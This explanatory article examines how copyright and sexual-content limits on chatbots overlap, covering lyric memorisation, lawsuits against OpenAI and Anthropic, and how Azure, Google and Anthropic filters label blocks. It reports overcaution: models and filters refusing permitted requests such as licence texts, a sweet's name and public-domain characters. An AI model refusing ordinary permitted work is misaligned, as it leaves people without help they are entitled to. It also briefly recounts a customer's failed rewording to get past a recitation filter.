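# Why users misread AI refusals when copyright and sexual-content filters overlap

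## Why song lyrics meet both a copyright limit and a sexual-content limit

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude refuse some requests because their developers restrict what they can write. A reproduction limit is meant to stop them from repeating copyrighted text, such as poems, newspaper articles and song lyrics. A sexual-content limit is meant to stop them from writing sexually explicit material. Companies set these limits for different reasons, and a request that breaks one usually doesn't involve the other, but a request for copyrighted lyrics that are sexually explicit can break both.

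The lyrics of "WAP", the 2020 hit by Cardi B and Megan Thee Stallion, are under copyright and almost entirely about sex. If a user asks for the full lyrics, a product with both limits could refuse for either reason. The user may see only a line such as "I can't help with that", which could refer to either one.

A refusal is any outcome in which an AI product does not deliver what someone asked for because of a rule. In a model refusal, the language model, the program that composes the answers, writes the refusal itself. In a filter block, separate software checks the request or the answer and stops it. That software is often a classifier, a program that assigns text to a category such as sexual content, usually by scoring it and comparing the score with a threshold. If a classifier scored the "WAP" lyrics at 0.97 for sexual content and the company had set the threshold at 0.8, the filter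 would block them.

### Memorisation

A limit on reproducing lyrics matters because language models can repeat songs from their training text. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the text its developers collected. The model mostly learns general patterns this way, such as grammar, facts and common phrases. But when a passage appears often enough in the training text, the model can learn the passage itself, so that each word makes the next one nearly certain. Researchers call this ability to repeat training text nearly word for word memorisation.

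The probability that a model writes out a particular text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each word, given the words before it. If a model gave each correct next word in a 300-word lyric a probability of 0.5, it would produce the whole lyric about once in 10^90 attempts. At 0.999 per word, it would succeed about three times in four. A long lyric that comes out intact is therefore very good evidence that the model memorised it rather than guessed well, even for someone who has never seen the training data.

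Lyrics are unusually easy for AI models to memorise because they are short, their choruses repeat, and the words of any famous song appear on many lyric sites, fan pages and forums. Developers did not need to seek them out. Anthropic told a US court that it needed essentially all publicly available web text to build Claude and collected lyrics only as a by-product, according to *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that tracks copyright cases against AI companies.

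Court cases also suggest how lyrics compare with longer works. In the US case *Kadrey v. Meta*, an expert used prompts designed to extract memorised text but could not get any of Meta's Llama models to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Fifty words is a trivial part of a novel but can be most of a chorus. The comparison is loose because Meta had trained its models not to recite, whereas in a German case about lyrics nobody needed special prompts to extract the text.

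### The German ruling on nine songs

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sampled ChatGPT's answers and found that it gave out members' lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes slightly altered. GEMA then sued OpenAI over nine songs, including the pop hit "Atemlos", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and Rolf Zuckowski's "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei", a children's song about Christmas baking. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I found largely for GEMA. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that one of the prompts that persuaded the judges was a request to reproduce the chorus of "Atemlos".

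OpenAI's main defences were that its models store no songs, only patterns drawn from all the training data, and that users are responsible for the output of their prompts. The court rejected both. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were so long and complex, and held that the words were "reproducibly contained in the model". That made the model a copy in law, however it stores them, and delivering the words to a user made a further copy. European law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. The judges accepted that this covers assembling training data, but not a model that contains whole songs.

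The court left a small opening for a company to escape liability if a user provoked the answer, because the company might then have lost control over it. Asking for a chorus in plain words does not count as provocation.

This part of the judgment matters most in practice for refusals because it makes the company responsible for how its model answers an ordinary request. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both inside the model and in its answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 or imprisonment for each breach. It also awarded damages and required OpenAI to disclose the revenue it had made from the lyrics. Developers can stop a product from outputting a song, even though they cannot easily remove it from a trained model.

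GEMA chose its nine songs after finding that ChatGPT would recite them, so the Munich ruling does not show how many songs a model has memorised. The judgment is also not final, and Hogan Lovells' case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists it as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. A week before the Munich decision, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that a model which has never contained a copy of a work is not itself an infringing copy. Taylor Wessing attributed the difference between the rulings mostly to proof, since Getty had produced no evidence that the model had memorised any of its pictures.

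In July 2026 the Munich court went further in the same direction, ruling against Suno, a music-generation company, in a case GEMA brought over six compositions. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, formats that discard some detail but still yield the original picture or song. The newsletter, unlike Taylor Wessing, describes a direct contradiction with the London ruling. Suno must pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) in the newspaper taz.

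### *Concord v. Anthropic* and the guardrail agreement

The main American case about lyrics is older and has resolved fewer questions. On 18 October 2023 a group of music publishers, including Universal, Concord and ABKCO, sued Anthropic over the lyrics of 500 songs. They asked for a court order that would require Anthropic, while the case ran, to keep its existing protections against lyric copying and to stop using unauthorised copies of their lyrics to train new models.

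The two sides settled the first part by agreement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) became binding when Judge Eumi K. Lee signed it on 2 January 2025. Anthropic must maintain its existing "Guardrails" and apply them consistently to future models and products. It may change them but not materially weaken them. If the publishers find that lyrics are getting through, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and either explain in detail when and how it will fix the problem or state clearly that it will not. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing. In March 2025 Judge Lee refused the second part, the ban on training. She found the request too broad and saw no proof of irreparable harm, according to Reuters' *Anthropic wins early round in music publishers' AI copyright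 case* (2025).

The agreement does not explain how the guardrails work. It places them on "text input and output", which could describe a separate filter, a specially trained model, or a combination. Levy (2024), in *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools*, calls them filters on responses to users' queries. Someone who asks Claude for a lyric and gets a refusal cannot tell from the agreement whether the model declined or a filter was triggered.

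It also gives Anthropic a clear legal incentive to be cautious, though this does not prove that Anthropic blocks too much. The publishers have a procedure for reporting lyrics that slip through, but users have none for reporting harmless text that the guardrails block by mistake. If Anthropic loosened the guardrails to help those users, it might breach the clause against weakening them.

The guardrails later counted against Anthropic in court. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports that Judge Lee dismissed several of the publishers' claims in March 2025, partly because they had not shown that Anthropic knew of any specific infringement. She let the revised claims proceed in October 2025. According to Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers*, she ruled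 that the guardrails "prove" Anthropic knew its users were generating protected lyrics. "Prove" is probably too strong a word for a decision at this stage, where a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

In 2026 both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The publishers moved first, on 23 March, by which time the case covered 499 songs. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), they argue that Anthropic copied all the lyrics to train Claude, and that Claude then produced the originals, distorted versions and AI-written substitutes on request. They deny that this is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, and complain that machine-written lyrics dilute the market for human songs. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,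 as saying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content", and allege that the company added copyright guardrails only after they sued.

Anthropic responded on 20 April with its own motion, covered in PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The company argues that training on lyrics along with billions of other works transforms them and is fair use. On the outputs, it argues that if anyone infringes, it is the person who prompts Claude, and that the publishers' own agents typed many of the prompts in evidence. It says it had long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them. It also told the court that the publishers had dropped two claims of indirect liability the night before it filed its brief.

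Much of the dispute is about why Claude can recite lyrics. Anthropic argues that the lyrics came in as a by-product of collecting the web, which would make recitation look like a side effect that the company has tried to suppress. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports the publishers' reply that a company with no particular need for their lyrics has no fair-use excuse for taking them, and that Claude's lyric outputs show the purpose of the copying. The court hearing the lawsuit has adopted none of these positions.

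Judge Lee heard the motions on 21 October 2026. She appeared open to the fair-use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics, as opposed to straight copies, might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a further hearing nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. The October hearings did not settle how much of a song, or how close an imitation, a chatbot may lawfully produce, so for now companies have to decide that for themselves.

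This suit is easy to confuse with a separate one that music publishers filed against Anthropic on 28 January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026), the publishers accuse Anthropic of downloading pirated lyrics through BitTorrent and name Amodei and the co-founder Benjamin Mann as defendants. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in early November a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. Anthropic had asked her to dismiss the claims about Claude's outputs and the removal of copyright information, but not the torrenting claim against the company, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). It argued, among other things,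 that the complaint gave no example of an output reproducing any of the songs.

BMG, another music company, has also sued Anthropic over lyrics. Anthropic has asked the court to dismiss the claim about outputs from its newer models, and a hearing is set for 24 February 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026).

### What companies forbid in sexual text

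The sexual-content limit comes mostly from company policy, which has been changing. OpenAI publishes its policy in the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarised the February 2025 edition, which sorted troublesome material by how strictly the model must avoid it. That edition prohibited sexual content involving minors outright. It classed erotica and gore as "sensitive" content, which the model could produce in appropriate contexts.

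The same edition made an exception for text that the user supplies. A user could paste in an erotic passage and ask the model to transform it, such as by translating or summarizing it, even if the model would not have written the passage from scratch. The exception did not cover sexual content involving minors.

An appropriate context is harder to define than a pasted text. One reader pressed ChatGPT on the point and posted its answer in the comments on Mowshowitz's blog. ChatGPT said that erotica was acceptable as part of a creative or artistic work but not when it was only titillating, and that the boundary was subjective. A chatbot's explanation of its own rules is weak evidence of what the rules are, but this boundary is hard to draw. "WAP", for example, is a work of art by any ordinary definition and is also obviously meant to titillate.

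Neither exception helps much with copyright for the same song. Artistic merit may get a text past the sexual-content limit, but not past a reproduction limit, since copyright protects creative works. Pasting in the lyrics removes the problem of memorisation, because the model no longer has to supply them. But a translation is still a new version of somebody else's song, and the agreement between Anthropic and the publishers covers "derivative works" as well as plain copies. So if a user pastes in "WAP" and asks for it in Spanish, the request could be within the rules on sexual text but doubtful under copyright.

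The Model Spec covers lyrics elsewhere, under respect for creators' rights. Mowshowitz notes that its first example there is a bare request for the lyrics of a named song by a named artist. He assumes that providing the full text goes too far and asks how much description would be acceptable instead, which is close to the question Judge Lee has been trying to get answered.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) ranks its instructions by authority. Root-level rules, which nobody can override, include avoiding behaviour that would break the law. Below them are system-level rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by user characteristics such as age. OpenAI could therefore loosen a limit on erotica for adults without changing the model's fixed prohibitions. OpenAI concedes that its models in use do not yet fully match the document, so it is a better guide to what the company intends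 than to what users will encounter.

OpenAI has long talked about loosening its limits on sexual content. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* reported the plan alongside an update of the Model Spec. In October 2025, CEO Sam Altman promised erotica for adult users, and people expected it that December. One of them complained in a forum post, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, that when asked about the rollout, ChatGPT said it would never allow explicit content again. By September 2026, after repeated delays, the adult mode had no launch date and ChatGPT's existing restrictions on erotica still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper.

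The reproduction limit depends on who owns the words, and the sexual-content limit depends on what they describe. "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" contains nothing a parent would object to, but a German court has forbidden OpenAI to reproduce it. The bawdy songs that Robert Burns collected in the eighteenth century are explicit but out of copyright. Both limits apply to "WAP". A licence from the song's publishers would settle the copyright question but leave the lyrics just as explicit. An adult mode would let adults read explicit text without giving OpenAI any right to copy these lyrics.

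## How separate filters end in one message

A chatbot's reply passes through several pieces of software, which often belong to different companies. Typically, an app sends the user's request to a service such as Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's paid service for using OpenAI's models. The service runs the language model and filters that check the request and the answer, then returns a result to the app. The app's developer decides what the user sees. A request for the lyrics of "WAP" can fail at any of these points. Microsoft describes its filters in more detail than Google or Anthropic, so the steps below mostly follow Azure.

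### The check on the request

Azure first runs classifiers on the prompt, the text that the app sends to the model. According to Microsoft, it blocks a prompt by default if its sexual-content classifier rates the text as medium severity or higher. Its filter for reproduced copyrighted text, which Microsoft calls "protected material" detection, checks only the model's answers.

A plain request for the lyrics of "WAP" would probably get past this stage, since it contains a title and nothing explicit. Pasting in the whole song and asking for a Spanish translation is riskier, because Azure could block that prompt for being explicit, though not for being copyrighted.

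When a filter stops a prompt, the service sends the app a 400 (bad request) error labeled "content_filter". This label is not a reason code, because it doesn't tell the app's developer which filter stopped the text. Microsoft's sample error adds only the sentence "The response was filtered".

Real errors can contain more detail. EverWorker's *KB002*, a software company's help page, reproduces one from Azure. It begins with a general statement that the prompt triggered Azure OpenAI's "content management policy" and a suggestion to modify the prompt. The results for each category appear further down, in a field named "innererror". The hate classifier found nothing, but the jailbreak detector, which looks for attempts to talk a model out of its rules, flagged the prompt. An app that displays only the opening sentence hides these results from the user.

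Some products also let the model search the web or use other tools, which adds more places to check. Microsoft lists four: the user's input, the request that the model sends to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. If a customer switches on the check for tool responses, explicit lyrics on a web page could stop the process before the model starts its answer.

### The model's own decision

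If the prompt passes the filters, the model may still refuse, and the rest of the system handles that refusal as ordinary text. Azure's filters let it through because Microsoft lists refusing to share copyrighted content, or changing the subject, as acceptable output. The service then reports a normal finish and sends the app no reason code. The only explanation is what the model wrote, which may not be the true reason.

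A model refusal can also look like a filter block. In *Azure OpenAI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Yoshioka (2025) described sending GPT-4.1 just the name of the Japanese sweet dorayaki. The reply was "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request," even though Yoshioka had turned off all the content filters. Writing the first half of the word in a different Japanese script fixed the problem.

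A moderator on Microsoft's external staff answered that the model's own refusal behaviour was the likely cause, not Azure's filtering. That may be right, but the service marked the response "incomplete", and a refusal that the model had written out in full should have counted as complete.

The same apology appears elsewhere on the forum. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, reported getting it for requests about booking medical appointments and building a job portal, with the filters for violence and self-harm set to block as little as possible. Another Azure customer received it in April 2026 with the label "content_filter", which suggests that a filter produced it. Users therefore can't tell from the wording whether the model or a filter produced the refusal, or which rule applied.

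### The check on the answer

The lyrics themselves usually first appear in the answer, where Azure can run both filters on the same words, though the two work quite differently.

According to Microsoft, the sexual-content filter uses a neural network to sort text into four severity levels. Statistical, educational and medical text counts as "safe" even if it mentions sex. Sex scenes in fiction and art are "low" unless they are extremely graphic. Explicit, graphic descriptions of arousal and sexual activity are "medium", while descriptions of abuse and detailed descriptions of sexual acts are "high". "WAP" is graphic enough that it seems more likely to be rated "medium" or "high" than "low", and the default setting blocks both "medium" and "high" text.

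App developers can move the threshold, but Microsoft's instructions are inconsistent about which direction is stricter. On one page, Microsoft correctly describes blocking everything from "low" upwards as the strictest setting. In its overview of guardrails, however, it calls the same setting "least restrictive" and blocking only "high" content "most restrictive", so a developer who relied on those labels to loosen the filter would tighten it.

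The reproduction filter checks whether the answer matches known text, with no levels of severity. For songs, Microsoft treats more than 11 words of a lyric as harmful. Shorter excerpts are acceptable if they are relevant to the request and not a substantial part of the song. Links to lyric pages and songs in the public domain are also acceptable. Other harmful or sensitive text is out of scope, so sexual content in a lyric doesn't affect this filter's result.

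A few changes to the request show how far apart the two methods are:

- A nine-word line from "WAP" is short enough to pass the reproduction filter but may still be too explicit for the sexual-content filter.
- A loose Spanish translation shares few words with the original, so a text match would probably miss it. The sexual-content classifier would still work, since Spanish is one of the eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested it.
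- An obscure song may be missing from the collection of known text, however strongly its owner objects to copying. Microsoft lets owners apply to have their text added.

The filters also return different amounts of detail. The sexual-content classifier reports a severity level. Microsoft's *Content Safety Service*, the technical reference for an early version of the matching tool, shows a reply that states only that "detected" is true, with no score or song title. Microsoft's equivalent filter for computer code can return the address of a public repository that contains the matching code, along with the licence. An app could therefore tell a programmer where a blocked passage came from, but it could not do the same for someone who asked for a lyric.

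### Stopping in the middle of a song

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the words as the model writes them, so the filters have to work on unfinished text. How they do this affects what the user sees.

In Azure's default mode, the service holds back each stretch of text until the filters have checked it. If a stretch fails, the user never sees it, though earlier stretches may already be on the screen. App developers can choose a faster mode that displays text immediately while the filters run. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the signal to stop then comes within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 200 words, which is enough for several verses. Microsoft recommends that apps remove text that a filter flags late. It also warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims, may not cover such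 text.

Microsoft's example of a blocked answer starts with a request for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". The prompt is rated "safe" in all four harm categories, and the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, begins to output the lyrics. The opening words reach the user. The four harm classifiers then rate the answer "safe" as well, but the reproduction filter detects a match and the stream stops. The exchange dates from November 2023, but Microsoft was still using it in 2026 in *Content streaming*, a newer guide for app developers.

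If the filters are down or too slow, Microsoft lets the answer through unchecked and attaches an error message saying so. The same request for a lyric could therefore be blocked once and allowed later, even if neither the rules nor the wording had changed.

### Azure's one label and its annotations

When a filter stops an answer, Azure sets a field named "finish_reason" to "content_filter". It uses that value for sexual content, copyrighted text, violence and everything else it filters. The details are in separate annotations, which list the result for each category. Here is the end of the "Hey Jude" response, with its last two messages joined together and cut down to the relevant fields:

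```json
{
  "finish_reason": "content_filter",
  "content_filter_results": {
    "sexual": { "filtered": false, "severity": "safe" },
    "protected_material_text": { "detected": true, "filtered": true }
  }
}
```

An app developer who reads only the first field can't tell which filter stopped the text. The annotations show that it was the reproduction filter, not the sexual-content filter. For "WAP", the finish reason would be the same, but the "sexual" entry would probably have "filtered" set to true and a severity of "medium" or "high".

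If "WAP" set off both filters, the annotations might list both, but an app could receive just one. In the "Hey Jude" example, the harm categories and the copyright match arrive in separate messages, so a stream that stops at the first problem might end before the other result arrives.

In its guide, Microsoft advises app developers whose stream stops unexpectedly to read the annotations in the last part of the response and identify the category. It also warns that these results can be empty if annotations are off or the app uses an old version of the interface.

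They can also be empty for reasons that an app developer cannot fix. On 14 April 2026, LaBossiere (2026) complained in *Content filters hitting with no explanation despite being set to annotate only* that GPT-5.2 was refusing questions as simple as what a named company does. The reply was the standard apology and the reason was "content_filter", but the field that should have listed the filters was null (empty). The day before, LaBossiere had briefly seen blocks for protected text and had responded by setting that filter to annotate without blocking.

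A volunteer moderator suggested that Azure has a second, built-in layer of filtering beneath the one customers control, and that blocks from this layer come back without details, which the volunteer called a "transparency gap". This is an informed guess from someone who does not speak for Microsoft, and the volunteer allowed that it might be a bug. Either way, LaBossiere's app had no category to pass on, although Microsoft tells customers to expect an error response "indicating which category triggered the filter".

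A month earlier, a customer had a similar problem with a research agent, a system that carries out many searches before it writes a report. Muru S (2026), in *Responses API with MCP Tool attached to o3-deep-research is failed*, reported that some runs stopped with the reason "content_filter", including one on a file containing only a few company names. A moderator on Microsoft's external staff explained that the filter also checks the model's internal reasoning, the searches it writes and the text those searches return. The service discards the intermediate steps when the filter stops a run, and the moderator said that "the exact trigger cannot be pinpointed after the fact". If a song lyric stopped such an agent while it was researching an article about pop music, the user might never learn the cause.

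### Google's separate codes

Google uses separate finish reasons for the two limits. In Google's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)*, RECITATION means that the model stopped because its text "potentially contains copyright violations", and SAFETY means that the text may have violated safety rules. An app that receives RECITATION for "Hey Jude" can tell the user from the code alone that copyright was the problem.

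The codes are less exact for explicit text because SAFETY covers more than sexual content. Google also has BLOCKLIST for forbidden terms, PROHIBITED_CONTENT for prohibited material and OTHER for everything else, so an explicit lyric could plausibly be blocked under any of several codes. A finish reason has only one value, so if the "WAP" lyrics violated both limits, the app would receive one code and might wrongly treat the other limit as not applying.

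A clear code also needs clear documentation, and "recitation" is an odd word for a copyright problem. Google's *FirebaseVertexAI Framework Reference*, written for developers of phone apps, explains it as text "flagged for unauthorized citations", which sounds like a referencing error. *FinishReason enum*, which documents a library for the programming language Dart, wrongly explains the code as "Model began looping". An app developer who trusted that page might tell users that the model had malfunctioned.

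Even a correct code does not always help. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a post on a Google forum, a customer describes using Google's model to extract text from documents. The customer had full rights to the documents, and the purpose of the job was to copy their text, but responses kept stopping with the code RECITATION. For some of the blocked responses, the service supplied a link to a web page containing the same text.

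The customer stated in the prompt that it had permission, then described the task as optical character recognition (reading text from images). It also made the model fill in a fixed template. None of this worked, and the customer asked Google for a way to exempt authorised content. The filter had apparently found a real match, but a match does not show who is allowed to copy the text. A music publisher digitising its own songbooks with the same service could be blocked too.

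### Anthropic's notice

Claude's users sometimes see the message "Output blocked by content filtering policy". Anthropic explains in its help page *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* that these blocks "generally arise" from its efforts to stop Claude from reproducing existing material, and do not reflect its judgement about "the propriety of any content". But the message sounds like a judgement that something in the answer was indecent or dangerous.

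The notice leaves out this fact, which is the most important one about the refusal for a user who asked for "WAP". The user has to search for the help page to learn that the block was probably due to copying rather than sexual content. The word "generally" on that page also allows for other causes, so even someone who finds it cannot be certain about a particular block.

Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers leaves open whether the guardrails it covers include a separate filter. The help page's fixed error message about blocked output suggests that Claude has software that stops answers after the model has started to write them. This software has the same purpose as the guardrails in the agreement, but the message doesn't prove that it is part of them.

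Anthropic acknowledges that the filter sometimes stops people who did not intend to copy anything. But it also says that people who try to get copyrighted content out of Claude may receive a warning, and that it may suspend or close their accounts for repeated violations. A user who thinks a lyric was too explicit, and keeps asking for a cleaner excerpt, could be adding to a record of copyright violations.

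Other companies' apps can pass the notice on unchanged. In *How to turn this off?*, a user of Cursor, an app for writing software, posted an error they got in January 2026 while using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It was titled "Bad request", gave Anthropic's sentence as the detail and indicated that retrying would not help. It included no category and no link to Anthropic's explanation. The title also implied that the user's input was at fault, although according to the detail, the filter had blocked the output.

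### Between the service and the screen

App developers often connect to AI services through a library, ready-made code that lets one app work with models from several companies. The library has to translate each company's codes into a common set, which can erase the difference between copyright and sexual-content filters. LangChain4j's *Enum Class FinishReason* has five values, including one for content filtering but none for copyright. When Google sends RECITATION, the library has to label it as content filtering or "other", or drop it.

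Pydantic, which makes a similar library, gives the example error message "Content filter triggered. Finish reason: 'content_filter'". The library also has a field for details from the original service, which could hold a more specific error code, but someone has to write the program to check for it.

The app's developer then chooses the final wording. Proto's *Content Filtering System*, product documentation that refers customers to Microsoft's guide to content filtering, explains that any input that triggers the moderation filter goes down a "fallback path" chosen by the customer's team. If the team writes one apology for that path, everyone whose input the filter stops will get the same generic message, which does not say which rule applied. This helps the team, which has to write and translate only one sentence and never has to tell a customer that their message looked pornographic.

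An app can keep the reasons for blocking a message separate. In Microsoft's playground, a test page for app developers, a blocked message produces a note in the chat that gives the type of risk and the point at which the filter caught it, according to Microsoft. UiPath's *May 2026* (2026), the release notes of a company that sells business automation software, describes two separate protections built on Microsoft's filters. "Harmful content" covers sexual text, violence, hate speech and self-harm, and checks material before and after the model runs. "IP protection" covers intellectual property and checks only what the model has written. These names are meant for the people who build the agents, who may or may not pass them on to users.

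Microsoft's Copilot Chat lets users turn off "harmful content protection" if their administrator allows it. Microsoft lists sexual material, violence, hate speech, fairness concerns and self-harm under that protection, but not copyrighted text. A user who turned it off and asked for the lyrics to "WAP" might reasonably expect to get them, but could still run into a limit on copying that the setting does not control.

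ChatGPT users have faced the same uncertainty with clean songs. In *Asking for lyrics of popular songs result in policy violations*, a user asked for the lyrics to "Take Me Home, Country Roads", received a policy warning, and could not tell which policy it referred to.

### Four songs compared

The table below shows what could happen if a user asked for the full lyrics of four songs by title. The songs are "WAP", the Beatles' "Hey Jude" and two old Scottish songs associated with Robert Burns, one of them from his bawdy collection. The Azure result for "Hey Jude" comes from Microsoft's example, and the other results follow from the published rules and codes. The table assumes that the model itself does not refuse and that the app shows a generic message for every block.

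| Song | Filters that may stop it | Azure's finish reason | Google's finish reason | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "WAP" (copyrighted, explicit) | Reproduction, sexual content or both | content_filter | RECITATION or SAFETY | Generic message, perhaps after a few lines |
| "Hey Jude" (copyrighted, clean) | Reproduction | content_filter | RECITATION | Generic message, perhaps after a few lines |
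| "Nine Inch Will Please a Lady" (free, explicit) | Sexual content | content_filter | SAFETY | Generic message, perhaps after a few lines |
| "Auld Lang Syne" (free, clean) | None, unless a filter makes a mistake | stop | STOP | The lyrics |

The bawdy Burns song is the hardest to predict. Microsoft tested its sexual-content classifier on English, but the song is in Scots, so the classifier may not flag an old dialect word for a body part as explicit. "Auld Lang Syne" should pass, since Microsoft exempts public-domain songs. Blocking it would be a false positive, and the user would see the same message as for "WAP".

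On these services, users see the same message for both limits mainly because of choices companies make after the filters have run. Google's codes separate copyright from safety, and Azure's annotations usually do too, so an app developer could often give the user at least a rough reason. Many users never see that reason because a library merges the codes or the app shows the same apology for every refusal. Anthropic publishes its usual reason on a help page but not in the notice itself. When the annotations are empty or the model wrote the refusal itself, the app has no reliable reason to show, so better wording in the app would not be enough.

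## What users conclude when no reason is given

Someone who gets a generic message has to decide whether to reword the request, give up, complain or try another product. The sensible choice depends on why the product refused, so people guess. Many post their guesses on public forums, where they can be compared with what probably happened.

### Two pop songs

In the OpenAI forum thread about "Take Me Home, Country Roads", the user had first asked ChatGPT for "Boulevard of Broken Dreams" and suspected that something in the lyrics had triggered the policy warning. That was reasonable if the user meant the Green Day song, which contains a swear word. But "Country Roads", whose most questionable lyric is a mention of moonshine, triggered the same warning.

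Trying a second song was a good test because it made offensive language an unlikely cause, though it didn't show what the real cause was. Another forum member suggested copyright. That is probably correct, since both songs are protected and neither is explicit, but nobody from OpenAI confirmed it.

The members then tried to work out how the filter operated. One had noticed that the text appeared more slowly with each paragraph and became very slow a few lines before the warning. This member suggested that a classifier might be checking the text more heavily as it looked more likely to be copyrighted. Another thought that complicated requests simply slow a model down. To compare the ideas, the first member timed a request with and without an extra "quick brown fox" part, and measured 8 tokens (word fragments) per second with it and 10 without. Two measurements can't settle the question, since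 a busy server could produce the same difference. None of the members had seen the filter, and the delay may have had nothing to do with it.

### Licences that Claude would not write

Users' wrong guesses are clearest when the blocked text has no sexual content at all. Programmers who publish their code usually add a standard licence, which sets out what other people may do with the code. They copy it word for word into its own file, and many now have an AI agent do this. Since 2025, several have seen Claude's notice "Output blocked by content filtering policy". According to Anthropic's help page, such blocks generally come from the limit on reproducing existing text, and standard licences are among the most widely copied texts. That limit is therefore the likely cause in all the cases below, but outsiders can't confirm it for any particular block.

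In September 2025, mccoyb posted *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license* on the programmers' site Hacker News, asking what in the licence could be causing the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had failed to download the text, and the filter stopped it when it tried to write the text out itself. When mccoyb pasted the whole licence into the request, Claude could create the file.

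The words were the same both times, so a filter triggered by their meaning should have stopped both attempts. Only the first attempt required Claude to supply the text from memory.

Another theory, from a commenter, was that Anthropic might be blocking licences to keep customers from accidentally giving away their own code. The risk was real, since someone else in the thread had seen Claude Code try to put an open licence on a proprietary project. But the filter didn't block the pasted licence, which would have given the code away just as effectively.

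The Cursor user who posted Anthropic's notice in January 2026 went through several theories in one thread, *How to turn this off?*. The first was that somebody had introduced an "aggressive and inappropriate policy rule" in the previous few days. Someone replied that the cause was Claude's "content safety filters". The user rejected this, called the block a bug, and attached the licence file that had triggered it. The same post also said that the blocks always came when the agent was writing something that "would make more sense to be copied from somewhere".

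This is very close to Anthropic's own explanation, but the user didn't recognise it as the reason. A few posts later, the user decided that Anthropic had no motive for blocking a licence and that Cursor, which had a history of careless updates, was more likely to be at fault. A later reply confirmed that the error came from Anthropic.

By May 2026 the theories had become more suspicious. In *Tell HN*, freedomben reported that Claude had failed to add the AGPLv3 to three separate projects. Some companies dislike this licence because it requires anyone who runs a modified version of the software as an online service to share the modified code. freedomben wrote that the block was "beginning to feel like an intentional decision" and that Claude might one day refuse to work on AGPL code altogether.

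The following month, a Reddit user proposed a motive. *Anthropic's Claude AI Blocks Copyleft Software Licenses*, on the news aggregator PulseAugur, quotes the user's warning that Anthropic may block licences that prevent commercial use. According to a summary PulseAugur added, written by Google's Gemini, Claude blocks the AGPL, the GPL and Apache 2.0 but allows the MIT and BSD licences. The summary also gave a garbled version of the Reddit theory as the explanation.

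The theory doesn't fit the list. None of these licences forbids commercial use, and Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence, closer to MIT and BSD than to the AGPL. Length separates the two groups better. The MIT and BSD licences have a couple of hundred words each, Apache 2.0 has well over a thousand, and the GPL and AGPL have more than five thousand. A filter that looks for long stretches of matching text would stop the three long licences and miss the short ones, regardless of its makers' views on free software. The file the Cursor user attached was 11.1 kilobytes, the size of the Apache licence.

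### Dracula in Paris

OpenAI's video app Sora 2 gave users more of a reason for its refusals, but they were still furious. The app launched at the end of September 2025 and produced copyrighted characters freely for a few days before it began refusing requests. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*, published eight days after the launch, reported that the app was refusing even public-domain characters, such as Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh. When the reporter asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris, the app replied that the content might violate "guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content".

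That notice points to copyright, though in language few people would use. Bram Stoker published *Dracula* in 1897, so the block looks like a false positive. But the filter may have been protecting a later film version of the count, which the notice gave no way to check.

On Reddit, one user asked whether OpenAI had just changed Sora's content policy, and almost 300 people replied. One estimated that the app was now flagging 90% of their requests. Futurism's *Sponge Who Knocks* reported that others called it "more restrictive than North Korea", and guessed that angry lawyers had been calling OpenAI's chief executive.

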